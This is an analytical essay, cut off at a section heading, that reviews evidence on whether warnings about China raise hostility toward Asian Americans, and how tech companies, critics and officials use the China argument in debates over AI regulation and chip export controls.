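Some warnings about China make Americans more hostile toward Asian Americans, at least for a short time. In three research projects, people who had just read about a Chinese threat expressed more resentment of Asian Americans or gave Chinese American job applicants lower ratings. Where the researchers described the size of the effect, they called it modest or limited. Another experiment, on the Chinese origin of COVID-19, found no effect. None of these studies used a message about AI, so nobody has shown that the China argument for AI safety does this kind of harm, which would fall mostly on people who had no part in the debate.

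### How fear of a country could spread to people

Some advocates argue that fear of a foreign state spreads to people the public associates with it, including citizens who have never lived there. One is Russell Jeung, a co-founder of Stop AAPI Hate, which collects reports of hostility toward Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders. In the Quincy Institute's *Can America Compete With China and Avoid Fueling Anti-Asian Hate?*, he and Jessica Lee argue that geopolitical anxiety has long led to spikes in anti-Asian abuse, and that officials who exaggerate the threat from China have restarted the cycle. People's Action (2021), a progressive advocacy group, adds that most Americans are poor at telling Asian ethnicities apart, so hostility toward one country can reach people with roots in other Asian countries.

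The Second World War is the clearest historical case. The government put about 120,000 people of Japanese descent in camps. In 1943, to keep China as an ally against Japan, it repealed the Chinese Exclusion Act, which had kept out Chinese workers since 1882 (Zhao, 2026, *The Costs of U.S.-China Militarized Rivalry for Chinese and Asian Americans*). The government's treatment of each group depended heavily on which country was the enemy. But a world war has a much stronger effect than a campaign message.

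Prejudice could also make people more hostile toward a foreign country. Inkstick's *What racial bias has to do with war* describes a study of how racial attitudes affect support for military action abroad, based on white Americans' survey answers from 1986 to 2016. So a poll showing that people who fear China also resent Asian Americans can't establish which attitude came first. Only an experiment can test whether the fear causes the resentment.

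### What happens after people read about a threat

*Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home*, a study posted by Stanford University's Asia-Pacific research center, tests the claim most directly. The researchers first analyzed CNN and Fox News transcripts from 2010 to 2020 and found that both channels increasingly portrayed China as a threat. Fox more often emphasized threats to the United States, and CNN threats to other countries, international institutions and populations.

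The researchers then ran a national survey and an experiment whose plans they registered before collecting the data. Stories about a Chinese threat increased both support for hawkish policy and resentment of Asian Americans, whether the threat was to the United States or to another country. The survey is weaker evidence than the experiment because people who already resent Asian Americans may seek out more stories about China.

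These effects were strongest among Republicans, although Yeung and Xu found that warnings moved the parties' foreign policy views roughly in parallel. The China argument is meant to win over conservatives, so it might do the most harm among its intended audience. Advocates also can't avoid the problem by talking about the danger to China's neighbors, because stories about threats to other countries had the same effect.

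In 2021, Ralston, who worked with Lin on the Belt and Road survey, gave more than 1,200 Americans a text about the United States' decline relative to China in economic strength, military power or prestige. Those who read about China's military rise scored 4% higher on a scale of resentment toward Asian Americans than a control group that read nothing on the subject. None of the texts blamed China or anyone else for the decline.

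Ralston's conclusion that more hostile language would do more damage is plausible, but he didn't test it. He also didn't give anyone a text about American decline that left out China, so some of the extra resentment may have come from worry about the country's future, which can make people less generous toward any group they see as outsiders.

The third project, described in The Diplomat's *Collateral Damage* (2025), measured how people judge individuals. The researchers had about 2,000 Americans read short items about world events. The last item covered a randomly chosen topic about China, such as Chinese spying in the United States, the Chinese government's regulation of religion or economic rivalry. Participants then rated 18 invented U.S.-born applicants for an entry-level job.

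After reading about spying, participants rated Chinese American applicants lower on qualities such as friendliness and trustworthiness. This happened when the job was marketing analyst or IT specialist at a government contractor, but not when it was history teacher. Stories about China's domestic policies did not change any applicant's ratings. The researchers describe the bias as limited in size and scope.

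The spying story also lowered ratings of Russian American applicants. It seems to have made people warier of anyone they connected with a rival country, so the cause was probably suspicion of foreign agents more than dislike of Asians in particular. Chinese Americans could still lose job offers because of that suspicion.

### Why the pandemic research is mixed

The best evidence against spillover comes from the first months of COVID-19. For *The Politicization of COVID-19 and Anti-Asian Racism in the United States*, Kim (2023) recruited 2,025 Americans in May 2020 and analyzed the answers of the 1,852 who identified as white, Black or Latino. One group read about sales of pet products, another read about the spread of the virus, and a third read the same text about the virus with a note that it had originated in China. Everyone then answered questions about minorities, including whether Asian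 Americans make the job market too competitive and whether it is annoying when they speak their own languages in public.

Neither text about the virus changed any of the results. Republicans didn't react differently from other people, and neither did those who believe that racial categories are fixed. The experiment had about 600 people in each group, enough for a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which social scientists usually consider small. An effect half that size would probably have gone undetected. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect from one short text, but it doesn't rule out a slight one.

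Kim suggests that attitudes toward Asian Americans are fairly stable, and that hostile rhetoric emboldens people who are already prejudiced instead of creating new prejudice. If that is right, a warning could increase harassment without changing average opinion, and a survey experiment would miss the increase.

Alternatively, the test may have come too late, because most people knew where the virus came from by May 2020. *How COVID-19 has impacted American attitudes toward China* (2026) supports this explanation. It analyzed 297 million Twitter posts from before mid-2020 and found that becoming aware of COVID-19 caused a sharp rise in anti-China attitudes. Kim's texts, by contrast, did not increase support for hardline policies toward China, so they are a poor test of whether worse views of China lead to hostility toward Asian Americans. Kim also left out the phrase "Chinese virus" because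 people might have reacted to Trump instead of China, so the null result doesn't show whether that phrase did any harm.

Thinking about an Asian country doesn't seem to be enough to cause hostility. Santia, Oden and colleagues (2022), in *The Other Side of the Pandemic*, showed 878 American adults a mock page of the Wall Street Journal's website in May 2020. Some read about South Korea's success against the virus, and others read a similar story about the United States alone. The South Korea story did not make people more inclined to avoid Asians, and it reduced opposition to immigration. South Korea is an ally, though, and the story praised it, so this result is only weak evidence of how warnings about China affect people.

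Santia and colleagues also added a headline about a racist incident against Asian Americans to the sidebar of some pages. The headline worsened attitudes toward Asians and increased opposition to immigration, possibly because some white readers took it as an accusation. Critics of the China argument could therefore do some harm by publicizing anti-Asian racism. But the participants were paid online volunteers, more than three-quarters of them college graduates, and I would want the result repeated before advising anyone to stay quiet about hate crimes.

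Favorable attitudes toward Asians declined at the height of the pandemic, according to a study described in *COVID-19 coverage linked to rise in anti-Asian sentiment, especially among Trump supporters* (Dolan, 2025). The researchers linked the decline to the severity of the outbreak and the intensity of news coverage, especially coverage that associated the virus with China. This counts against the idea that such attitudes are fixed. But deaths, lockdowns, news stories and Trump's language came at about the same time, and a study without random assignment can't fully separate their effects.

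### Do Americans distinguish Chinese people from Asian Americans?

If Americans lump all East Asians together, hostility toward China should extend to Asian Americans. *The moral filter of patriotic prejudice* (He and Xie, 2022) tested this in May 2021 with a nationally representative sample of about 4,000 adults. Each participant saw a photo of the same East Asian man and was told at random that he lived in New York, Beijing or Tokyo. His facial expression and job also varied. Participants then rated him from 1 to 7 on four qualities.

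| Quality | New York | Beijing | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 5.12 | 4.79 | 5.10 |
| Moral | 5.14 | 4.83 | 5.06 |
| Competent | 5.43 | 5.26 | 5.40 |
| Warm | 4.52 | 4.28 | 4.43 |

Participants rated the man lowest when they thought he lived in Beijing, and gave him about the same rating whether they thought he lived in New York or Tokyo. So on average, Americans distinguish Chinese people in China from other East Asians. The gap between Beijing and New York was wider among people who saw China as more of a threat. The man in Beijing scored 0.19 points lower on trustworthiness than the man in New York in the third of the sample least worried about China, and 0.54 points lower in the most worried third.

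Those figures show how people who fear China see Chinese people, but little about how they see Asian Americans. If fear of China also lowered the New York man's ratings, both scores would drop and the gap could stay the same. He and Xie also measured fear of China without changing it, so the fear may not have caused the distrust.

The differences between counties are more worrying. People in counties where Trump won a larger share of the 2016 vote rated the man as less trustworthy and less moral wherever he lived, and the drop was steepest when he lived in New York. Residents of strongly Republican counties rated all three men about the same, while residents of strongly Democratic counties rated them higher overall but still put the man in Beijing below the man in New York. The comparison is between counties, so it doesn't show whether the Republican voters in them were the ones who drew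 no distinction. Still, it is a reason not to assume that conservative audiences will separate a warning about China from their feelings about Asian Americans.

An international experiment found stronger evidence that hostility follows political rivalry than that it follows race. According to APARC's *New Study Reveals Geopolitical Rivalries Shape Attitudes Toward Immigrants*, researchers asked people in 22 democracies to choose between pairs of invented candidates for permanent residency. People strongly preferred candidates from non-rival countries, even over candidates from rival countries with a similar racial and cultural background. Beyond this effect, the researchers found minimal evidence of anti-Asian feeling. The candidates were immigrants, however, so the experiment can't show whether the rivalry effect extends to Chinese Americans born in the United States.

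### The record of harm

Zhao, a China scholar at the University of Denver, argues that the militarized rivalry with China has fueled racism against Asian Americans. The paper, published by Brown University's Costs of War project in March 2026, describes hate crimes, investigations of scientists and bans on buying property. It is a useful record of these harms, but it provides weaker evidence of how much talk about China contributed to them.

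Estimates of the increase in hate crimes vary widely by source. Zhao cites increases of 124% from 2019 to 2020 and 339% from 2020 to 2021, which together would mean almost ten times as many crimes in two years. Axios' *America's most anxious racial group* (2026) gives an increase of about 200% since 2015, or three times as many. Some counts cover only certain places, such as the 16 large cities behind the 149% rise that Jeung and Lee cite for 2020. Zhao also describes nearly 11,500 reports to Stop AAPI Hate as hate crimes, but Santia and colleagues say the incidents reported in this period included verbal harassment.

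Anti-Asian hate crimes rose sharply during the pandemic, but relations with China were worsening at the same time. Zhao argues that the virus can't be the whole explanation. Trump started saying "China virus" after a Chinese official claimed that the US Army had brought it to China, and attacks continued to rise under Biden, who did not use such language. These points show that politics was involved, but not how many attacks would have happened if American leaders had said nothing about China, because the pandemic also continued under Biden.

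Hostility to Asian Americans hasn't closely followed hostility to China, which suggests that hostility to China isn't the main cause. Axios' *A quarter of U.S. adults see Chinese Americans as a "threat"* (2025) reports that 40% of Americans in 2025 believed Asian Americans were more loyal to their countries of origin than to the United States. Zhao notes that this was double the share in 2021. Over the same four years, the share who called China an enemy in Pew's surveys fell by 8 points among Republicans and rose by only 2 among Democrats.

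Both parties' hostility to China has since fallen further, but Stop AAPI Hate's *Half of AA/PIs Experienced a Hate Act in 2025* (2026) reports high levels of anti-Asian hate for the third year in a row. The group blames xenophobic rhetoric and the Trump administration's immigration policies. Its figures are self-reported, and a "hate act" need not be a crime. The head of The Asian American Foundation told Axios that violence may be declining even as anxiety persists, and he linked that anxiety to immigration debates, questions about citizenship and tensions with China.

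Government actions were much more clearly linked to China. In 2018, the Justice Department set up the China Initiative to stop economic espionage. Three years later, according to Zhao, prosecutors had charged 148 people, and 40 of them had pleaded guilty or been convicted, mostly over minor failures to disclose information. In one failed case, the government accused Gang Chen, an MIT professor and American citizen, of grant fraud and dropped the charges a year later. By then, MIT had barred him from campus and his laboratory had fallen apart. The Biden administration ended the program in 2022.

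These investigations happened because officials saw China as a threat, so it's fair to count them among the harms of that view. But public speeches were probably not the main cause. In 2015, before Trump took office, prosecutors charged Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, with passing technology to China. They dropped the case after four months.

State lawmakers have also used the threat from China to justify limits on who can buy land and homes. By August 2025, 30 states had passed 54 such laws, 50 of them since 2021. The laws restrict foreign buyers, and not all of them single out China, but Florida's does. It bans many Chinese immigrants, including some who live in the United States legally, from buying homes in much of the state because of their nationality. Buyers who break the law can face up to five years in prison.

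### Does it help to name the Chinese government?

Many people who warn about China say they object to its government or the Communist Party, not its people. People's Action recommends distinguishing legitimate criticism of the Chinese government from exaggeration of the threat. Ralston repeats the group's advice to be specific about the target of criticism and not to confuse human rights problems with military threats. This is sensible advice, but none of the researchers above compared a warning about "the Chinese government" with the same warning about "China" or "the Chinese", so their studies don't show how much the wording helps.

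The indirect evidence is mixed. Stories about the Chinese government's domestic policies left ratings of Chinese American job applicants unchanged, but a story about Chinese government spying lowered them, probably because a spy could be working in the next office and a regulator in Beijing could not. He and Xie's profile presented a man in Beijing as a doctor, a computer programmer or a janitor and mentioned no connection to the state, but people who feared China still distrusted him.

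The political record gives more reason to doubt that distinguishing the Communist Party from the Chinese people protects against prejudice. Zhao notes that Mike Pompeo, Trump's secretary of state, drew that distinction sharply in 2020. That same year, the FBI director was calling for a "whole-of-society" response to China, and the China Initiative was still under way. In 2024, members of Congress repeatedly challenged TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, over links to China and asked whether he belonged to the Communist Party, although he had made clear that he was a citizen of Singapore. Naming the party offered no protection in that case because its name was used as the insult.

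### Which AI messages carry the most risk

Polls and message tests on AI have mostly asked about AI and China, so they can't show how the China argument affects opinions of Asian Americans. But some versions of the argument resemble texts that caused harm in these experiments. People who make the race argument often warn that America could fall behind China, and Ralston's texts said it was already falling behind. People who argue for guarding model weights often warn about Chinese theft, and the spying story reduced participants' trust in Chinese Americans who had applied for an IT job.

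This creates a conflict for AI safety advocates, because the warnings that best match voters' existing worries, about cyberattacks and theft, may also do the most damage. A message about chip exports looks safer. When Warren says not to send chips to China, her target is an American company that wants to sell them, and listeners have no reason to suspect a Chinese American colleague.

The policies that advocates propose matter as well as their warnings. Export controls restrict what companies sell, but rules that protect model weights from spies can also restrict people. A company that responded to such rules by watching its Chinese American staff more closely would repeat the mistakes of the China Initiative. In a 2021 survey that Zhao cites, about half of scientists of Chinese descent reported considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance. Departures of such scientists from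 the United States rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, rising faster after the initiative began. If that happened in AI, American developers would lose some of the talent they need. Advocates can reduce the risk by asking for security rules that limit every employee's access to model weights, regardless of ancestry.

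## Why do AI ethics and progressive critics reject the China argument, and who gains from it?

Critics reject the China argument mainly because technology companies have spent years using it to fight regulation and win public money. The record since 2018 supports this criticism of the race argument, but not the broader claim that warnings about China always serve the industry. Export controls cost chip companies sales, and some people who want America to keep its lead have nothing obvious to gain from saying so. The critics also have a good case that the Chinese government has not been racing toward AGI, but Chinese companies could still catch up with American ones.

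Many of these critics work on AI ethics, so they focus more on present harms, corporate power and discrimination than on a future loss of control. The most prominent group is the AI Now Institute, which Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee, co-founded at New York University. Other critics are antiwar writers, environmental campaigners and scholars of China. They make several complaints, and someone could accept one and reject the rest.

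### A shield against regulation

The oldest complaint is that companies use China to avoid rules at home. In 2019, AI Now reported that the loudest warnings of an "AI arms race" came from the technology industry and the defense establishment. Whittaker has described the idea as "a really convenient narrative", in remarks that AI Now reproduced on its website. She said it draws on nationalism and old fears of communism, and makes any pause to consider ethics look like an obstacle to winning.

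The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) describes in more detail how companies did this. In 2019, Sheryl Sandberg, then a senior executive at Facebook, responded to talk of breaking up technology companies by saying that nobody would break up Chinese ones. In 2021, a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper claiming that antitrust bills in the House threatened national security, partly because they would restrict mergers by American companies but not by foreign rivals. Twelve former security officials then made a similar argument in a letter. Politico reported that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to big technology companies.

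Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave the clearest early example when he testified to the Senate in April 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. He said that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave the country behind Chinese competitors. An Associated Press photographer captured his notes, which show that he also planned to say, if senators raised a breakup of Facebook, that it would strengthen Chinese companies. Two years earlier, according to Transformer, he had gone jogging in Tiananmen Square to court the Chinese government.

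Opponents of regulation have also described China in contradictory ways. In disputes over privacy, they have said that Chinese companies can use people's data without limits. The AI Now Institute replies that China has a growing body of data protection law and has taken antitrust action against its own giants, such as Alibaba and Tencent. At Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, a speaker instead warned against copying China's regulations because its state-driven approach harms the public, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). Shyam Sankar, an executive at the defense software company Palantir, objected in April 2023 that China was making AI models display socialist characteristics. The AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* lists his remark among the arguments against a pause in AI development.

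American rules might put American companies at a disadvantage if China regulates too little, but that worry mostly disappears if China regulates heavily. Different people made these claims about China, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but they all concluded that America should be wary of regulating its companies.

Opponents also used the China argument against SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", Transformer reports. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. But opponents also relied widely on ordinary economic arguments about innovation, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat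 China'*. The website is good evidence that investors thought a warning about China was worth paying for, but not that the warning decided the outcome.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, funds the American Edge Project, which has made the race argument its main message. Responsible Statecraft reports that Meta has spent more than $85 million on the group, but doesn't give the years. It also says the group's ads called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". In 2025, the group ran Facebook and television ads about an AI race with China, and its chief executive argued that a rush of uncoordinated state laws would let China surge ahead. Meta develops AI models, so it would benefit if states held back from regulating AI.

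The same year, the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. By Transformer's count, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply and cited it in support of every policy it wanted, including faster data center construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google used similar language about a global competition, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. A Chinese developer that ignored American copyright law might well have more data to train on, but that reasoning would justify dropping almost any rule that costs American companies money.

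In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Transformer reports that the super PAC raised over $100 million to support candidates who favor the industry's agenda and to oppose policies that help China gain "global AI superiority". Supporters of AI rules also campaign on China, as Public First Action planned to do in its ads for Ricketts.

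These cases leave little doubt that companies use the race argument against regulation, but it is harder to tell how often it works. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, has said that policymakers who start out in favor of AI regulation change their tone when he brings up China, though he is not a neutral judge of his own influence. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that attaching the word "China" to anything in Washington gets it done. But the argument clearly failed in the Senate, which voted 99–1 against the moratorium on state AI laws.

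Politicians have also cited China to defend decisions they had already made. Trump promised before the election to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and he did so on his first day back in office. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks then said that R1 had proved Trump right.

The Biden administration is the best evidence that fear of China doesn't have to prevent regulation. Its senior officials told Axios privately that every move they made on AI was meant to keep China from getting ahead, yet they imposed safety reporting requirements on AI companies, in an order that Trump later revoked. In a 2021 order on competition, Biden had also argued, contrary to the industry, that America should answer foreign monopolies with more competition at home.

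### Public money and military contracts

Other critics say that fear of China moves public money into military AI. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, says in the institute's *The A.I. Cold War* that the arms race now drives policies "designed to boost the tech industry". She adds that the race helps companies avoid scrutiny of military systems and win government favors with unproven technologies. The Responsible Statecraft article objects mostly to the obsession with speed, because developers and generals who think the only danger is coming second have no reason to stop and ask whether a system is safe.

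Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, is central to this criticism. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. The commission warned in its 2021 final report that, without action, America would probably lose its lead in AI to China within a decade. It called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and closer ties between the military and commercial AI companies. Schmidt then continued this work at the Special Competitive Studies Project, the nonprofit that later surveyed Americans with Gallup. In August 2023, he founded White Stork, a startup developing AI attack drones for Ukraine.

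The commission's recommendations went beyond what large technology companies wanted. It warned that the concentration of AI in a few companies threatened American competitiveness, and it recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. AI Now is unimpressed by the warning about concentration. Officials who took up that concern proposed a public pool of computing power for researchers, which AI Now expects them to rent from the same few companies.

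The Defense Department's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer, but this is weaker evidence than critics suggest. The request slightly more than doubled, well short of the fivefold increase the commission wanted. Congress also decides how much of a request to fund. The release of ChatGPT and the war in Ukraine gave the military other reasons to want more AI.

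Transformer adds that Palantir won military contracts worth up to $10 billion. That is more than five times the Pentagon's AI request for 2024, so the total must be spread over many years or include work outside the AI budget. Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI systems, got a $249 million deal in 2022. Alexandr Wang, then its chief executive, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. But the AI Now Institute dates his testimony to July 2023, so it can't have won Scale the earlier contract.

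The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling the president that America must win the "AI war". Michael Kratsios, a former managing director at Scale, became head of the White House science office. Both facts show how close Scale is to the government, but neither proves that it received money it didn't deserve.

Companies that once kept their distance from the military have also moved closer. The AI Now Institute reported in 2025 that OpenAI changed its policy in January 2024 to allow military uses. Meta offered its models for national security work that November. In February 2025, Google ended its ban on using its AI for weapons and surveillance, despite employee protests. These companies could cite the race with China as a patriotic reason for a profitable decision. Khlaaf's point about scrutiny is harder to test,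 because outsiders can't see how the military checks its AI systems.

### Does China want to win the same race?

People who make the race argument usually assume that the Chinese government wants what American AI companies want. Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, disputes this in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*. He argues that China puts long-term development first, while American companies pursue superintelligence. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), those companies are mainly racing one another.

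Transformer set out the evidence for this view in May 2026:

- China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its aim is to spread AI through existing industries, boost the economy and cope with demographic problems.
- In the Five-Year Plan released in March 2026, the government says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI.
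- The government has made no concerted move to centralize the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI would require.
- Chinese scientists disagree about whether larger language models can lead to AGI. Several prominent ones think that AI must first learn to act in the physical world.

The Transformer article drew on *When the Chips Are Down*, a then forthcoming paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. It has since appeared as a working paper dated April 28, 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) still listed it as unpublished in October, so the paper had probably not yet passed peer review. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for think tanks that shaped American policy on China and has close links to Anthropic.

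Official plans can't settle the question, since a government could hide its most ambitious project, although it would be difficult to hide the computing power. A better objection is that Chinese companies have their own goals. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer replies that they invest far less than American companies, and compares the roughly $2 billion Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion Microsoft put into OpenAI. But Zhipu is a startup, and the comparison leaves out Alibaba, which has far more of its own money to spend.

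Hawks think China's behavior matters more than its documents. According to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026), Chinese developers have closed the gap with American ones at the Communist Party's behest and with its help, often by suspicious means. Rosen's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (2026) describes a House hearing at which the Republican chairman called the smuggling of advanced chips to China a "pervasive threat".

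These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because China can want the best chips and models for its economy, police and army without trying to be the first to build AGI. Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, says that Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. In written testimony for a House hearing in April 2026, he said that the United States would hold "the decisive advantage" if computing power and AGI were all that mattered.

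The critics are probably right that Beijing has not committed itself to a race for AGI, but wrong if they conclude that the countries aren't competing. That weakens the race argument most, because if China isn't sprinting toward AGI, America can slow down with less fear that China will get there first. It does less to weaken the argument for denying China advanced chips, since someone can want to keep them from the Chinese military whatever Beijing thinks about AGI.

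Critics also fear that Americans who warn of a race with China could start one. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Rendall and colleagues think that China does "not yet" appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that Washington should avoid provoking it. They warn that a race could end with a rival in front, with a war, or with humans losing control of AI. Loss of control is the main worry of AI safety advocates, so they have their own reason to reject the race argument.

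This view isn't confined to progressives. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs) that neither country can achieve true dominance. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), argues that the contest is neither a race nor worth pursuing.

### What would America win?

Some critics think an AI race with China would be a bad idea even if it were real. In July 2019, when China's government was already using AI to watch its citizens, a writer for The Intercept asked why Americans should want to beat China at building tools of social control, and concluded that second place sounded "more than fine". He also criticized Democrats. Pete Buttigieg, then running for president, had warned in a debate that China could soon far surpass America in AI. Buttigieg had also warned about China's authoritarian model,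 which the writer thought was a strange reason to invest more in the same technology.

The weakness of this argument is that AI has many uses besides surveillance. A country that fell behind in AI could also fall behind in medicine, cybersecurity or defense. But the writer is right that people who talk about winning rarely say what they want to win, and they may be defending very different things.

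Environmental groups have since applied the criticism to data centers. Food & Water Watch's *The Real “AI Race” Isn’t With China* (2026) calls for a national pause on building them. The group says that companies dismiss local questions about water, pollution and electricity prices by suggesting that any delay helps China. It also says that the investor Kevin O'Leary had no evidence when he accused the movement against data centers of taking Chinese money, and that Fox News had to retract its coverage of his claims.

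The record supports part of the group's argument. OpenAI cited China as a reason to speed up data center construction, and so did the Trump administration in its plan for winning the race. But the group also says that enormous data centers are "required" only because American companies are chasing AGI, when companies also need them to serve customers who already use AI products. The group's definition of AGI, as computers that mimic human consciousness, is also unusual, since a system could have human-level abilities without being conscious.

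The group also claims that China can build language models almost as quickly as American companies without making AGI its main goal. If so, the group may be right that bigger data centers are a poor way to stay ahead, but a hawk would conclude that the American lead is fragile and that the country should build faster. Communities near a planned data center don't need to settle that argument, because their complaints are about water and electricity.

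### Cold War language and stereotypes

In 2021, AI Now launched a series of essays about how Americans discuss Chinese technology. In its introduction, Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak wrote that the dominant stories echo the Cold War and are often Sinophobic. They objected to descriptions of China as a single bloc facing a democratic West. They also objected to calls for "clean networks" free of Chinese technology, because the phrase associates China with dirt. They wanted to hold both American and Chinese actors to account for violating people's rights, and thought that arguing over whose abuses were worse distracted from all of them.

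Some remarks in the AI Now timeline fit the charge. In 2019, Craig Smith, who hosted the podcast of Schmidt's commission, said that China could train AI on its people's data with little resistance, partly because of "Confucian culture". In 2023, an Air Force general said that the American military's approach to AI was more ethical than its adversaries' because America is a "Judeo-Christian society". Both men explained a government's conduct by the culture of a whole people. In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, McInerney (2024) treats such language as anti-Chinese racial rhetoric and connects it to the idea of a clash of civilizations.

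These stereotypes are also inaccurate. Lively public disputes in China over facial recognition in parks and apartment complexes contradict the claim that Chinese people don't mind giving up privacy. The stereotype also leaves out Chinese people who protest, such as delivery and other gig workers who have spoken out about their conditions, even though critics of the Chinese state could cite them as evidence.

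Most entries in the timeline concern economic or military rivalry and make no claim about Chinese culture, so they don't show that the race argument is "often" Sinophobic. But a warning can cause harm without using a stereotype. In the experiments on anti-Asian hostility, a plain news story about spying lowered the ratings of Chinese American job applicants.

### Who pays for chip controls

The technology industry opposes some of the policies that the China argument supports, which suggests that the argument does not serve only the industry. In its 2025 account, the AI Now Institute itself calls the arms race a "double-edged sword" for some companies, because export controls close off a huge market and have left Nvidia and Oracle "deeply unhappy". A trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also opposed tighter controls, according to Transformer. National security experts,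 in turn, were angry at Trump when he allowed Nvidia to resume selling its H20 chips to China in 2025, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025).

The table shows how the two arguments affect different kinds of companies.

| Companies | If the race argument wins | If the denial argument wins |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers, such as OpenAI and Google | Fewer rules, faster data center construction | Weaker Chinese competitors, but perhaps new security duties |
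| Chip companies, such as Nvidia and AMD | More chip sales at home | Lost sales in China |
| Military contractors, such as Palantir | More military spending on AI | Little direct change |

The critics' account of who gains therefore fits the race argument much better than the denial argument, though American AI developers do benefit when their Chinese competitors can't get chips. AI Now counts export controls among the policies that "boost the interests of dominant AI firms". That is plausible for companies that train models but wrong for those that sell chips. The two groups disagreed publicly at an event in September 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that selling chips to China was "mortgaging our future". Lisa Su, who runs AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should be subject to controls but, like Nvidia, wanted the world to use American technology, according to Axios' *Race with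 China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

### When interested people are right

A claim can serve someone's interests and still be true, so the critics' evidence about motives can't settle whether China is a threat. The claims have to be checked one by one. The Nvidia scandal seemed to confirm hawks' warnings that American chips were reaching China. Schmidt's 2017 prediction that China would be better than America at AI by 2025 held up less well, since Chan's testimony the following year suggests that America was still well ahead in computing power.

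Some people who make the race argument seem to have used it as a sales technique. According to The New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched a secret project to build AGI, and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. Transformer quotes one official who later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

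Other cases are ambiguous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 essay that the free world's survival depended on beating China to AGI, and called for a trillion-dollar buildout of computing power and energy. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers, and it now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. He stands to profit if people believe him. But someone who sincerely expected such a buildout would make the same investments, so the fund is weak evidence about his sincerity.

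The strongest evidence that the China argument is sincere comes from the officials who designed Biden's chip controls. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the policy to a small group who had worked together at a Georgetown research center and in the White House. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched threats to humanity's survival at Oxford. Open Philanthropy funded the research center, and critics can fairly ask how much influence one foundation should have. But these officials restricted sales by some of America's most valuable companies, which would be unlikely if the whole industry had captured the policy.

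Amodei has defended an American lead most fully. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente", a group of allied democracies that would develop AI quickly while keeping advanced chips from their rivals. They would use AI to strengthen their armies and offer its economic benefits to authoritarian countries that became democratic. He has also warned that China could overtake America economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. His position on chips suits his company, Anthropic, which sells no chips and competes with Chinese developers. His September 2026 call for the industry to slow down is harder to explain as self-interest, although a slowdown that applied to everyone would also protect the leading companies.

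Whatever his motives, he disagrees with the critics on substance. He thinks a lead over China gives democracies room to develop AI safely, while Rendall and colleagues fear that pursuing a lead could make China race and leave both countries less safe. Neither side can prove its case yet, because nobody knows how Beijing would respond if America kept its lead and also slowed down.

People who take the threat from China seriously can still reject the industry's case against regulation. *Regulate or Compete?*, an essay from the AI safety community, argues that America's lead and the risks of AI are both large enough to justify guardrails, even if they stifle some innovation. The weak point of that argument is its reliance on the lead, because whenever a Chinese developer advances, companies can say that the lead has become too small for such rules.

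## Does the China argument drive progressives away from AI safety?

Little evidence suggests that the China argument drives progressives away from AI safety, but nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle it. The answer also depends on which progressives people mean. Most Democratic voters want AI rules whether or not a pollster mentions China. Bernie Sanders, the best-known progressive in the Senate, fears losing control of AI and opposes racing China. AI ethics researchers mostly disagree with AI safety advocates about which harms matter most, and would do so even if nobody mentioned China.

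### What Democratic voters prefer

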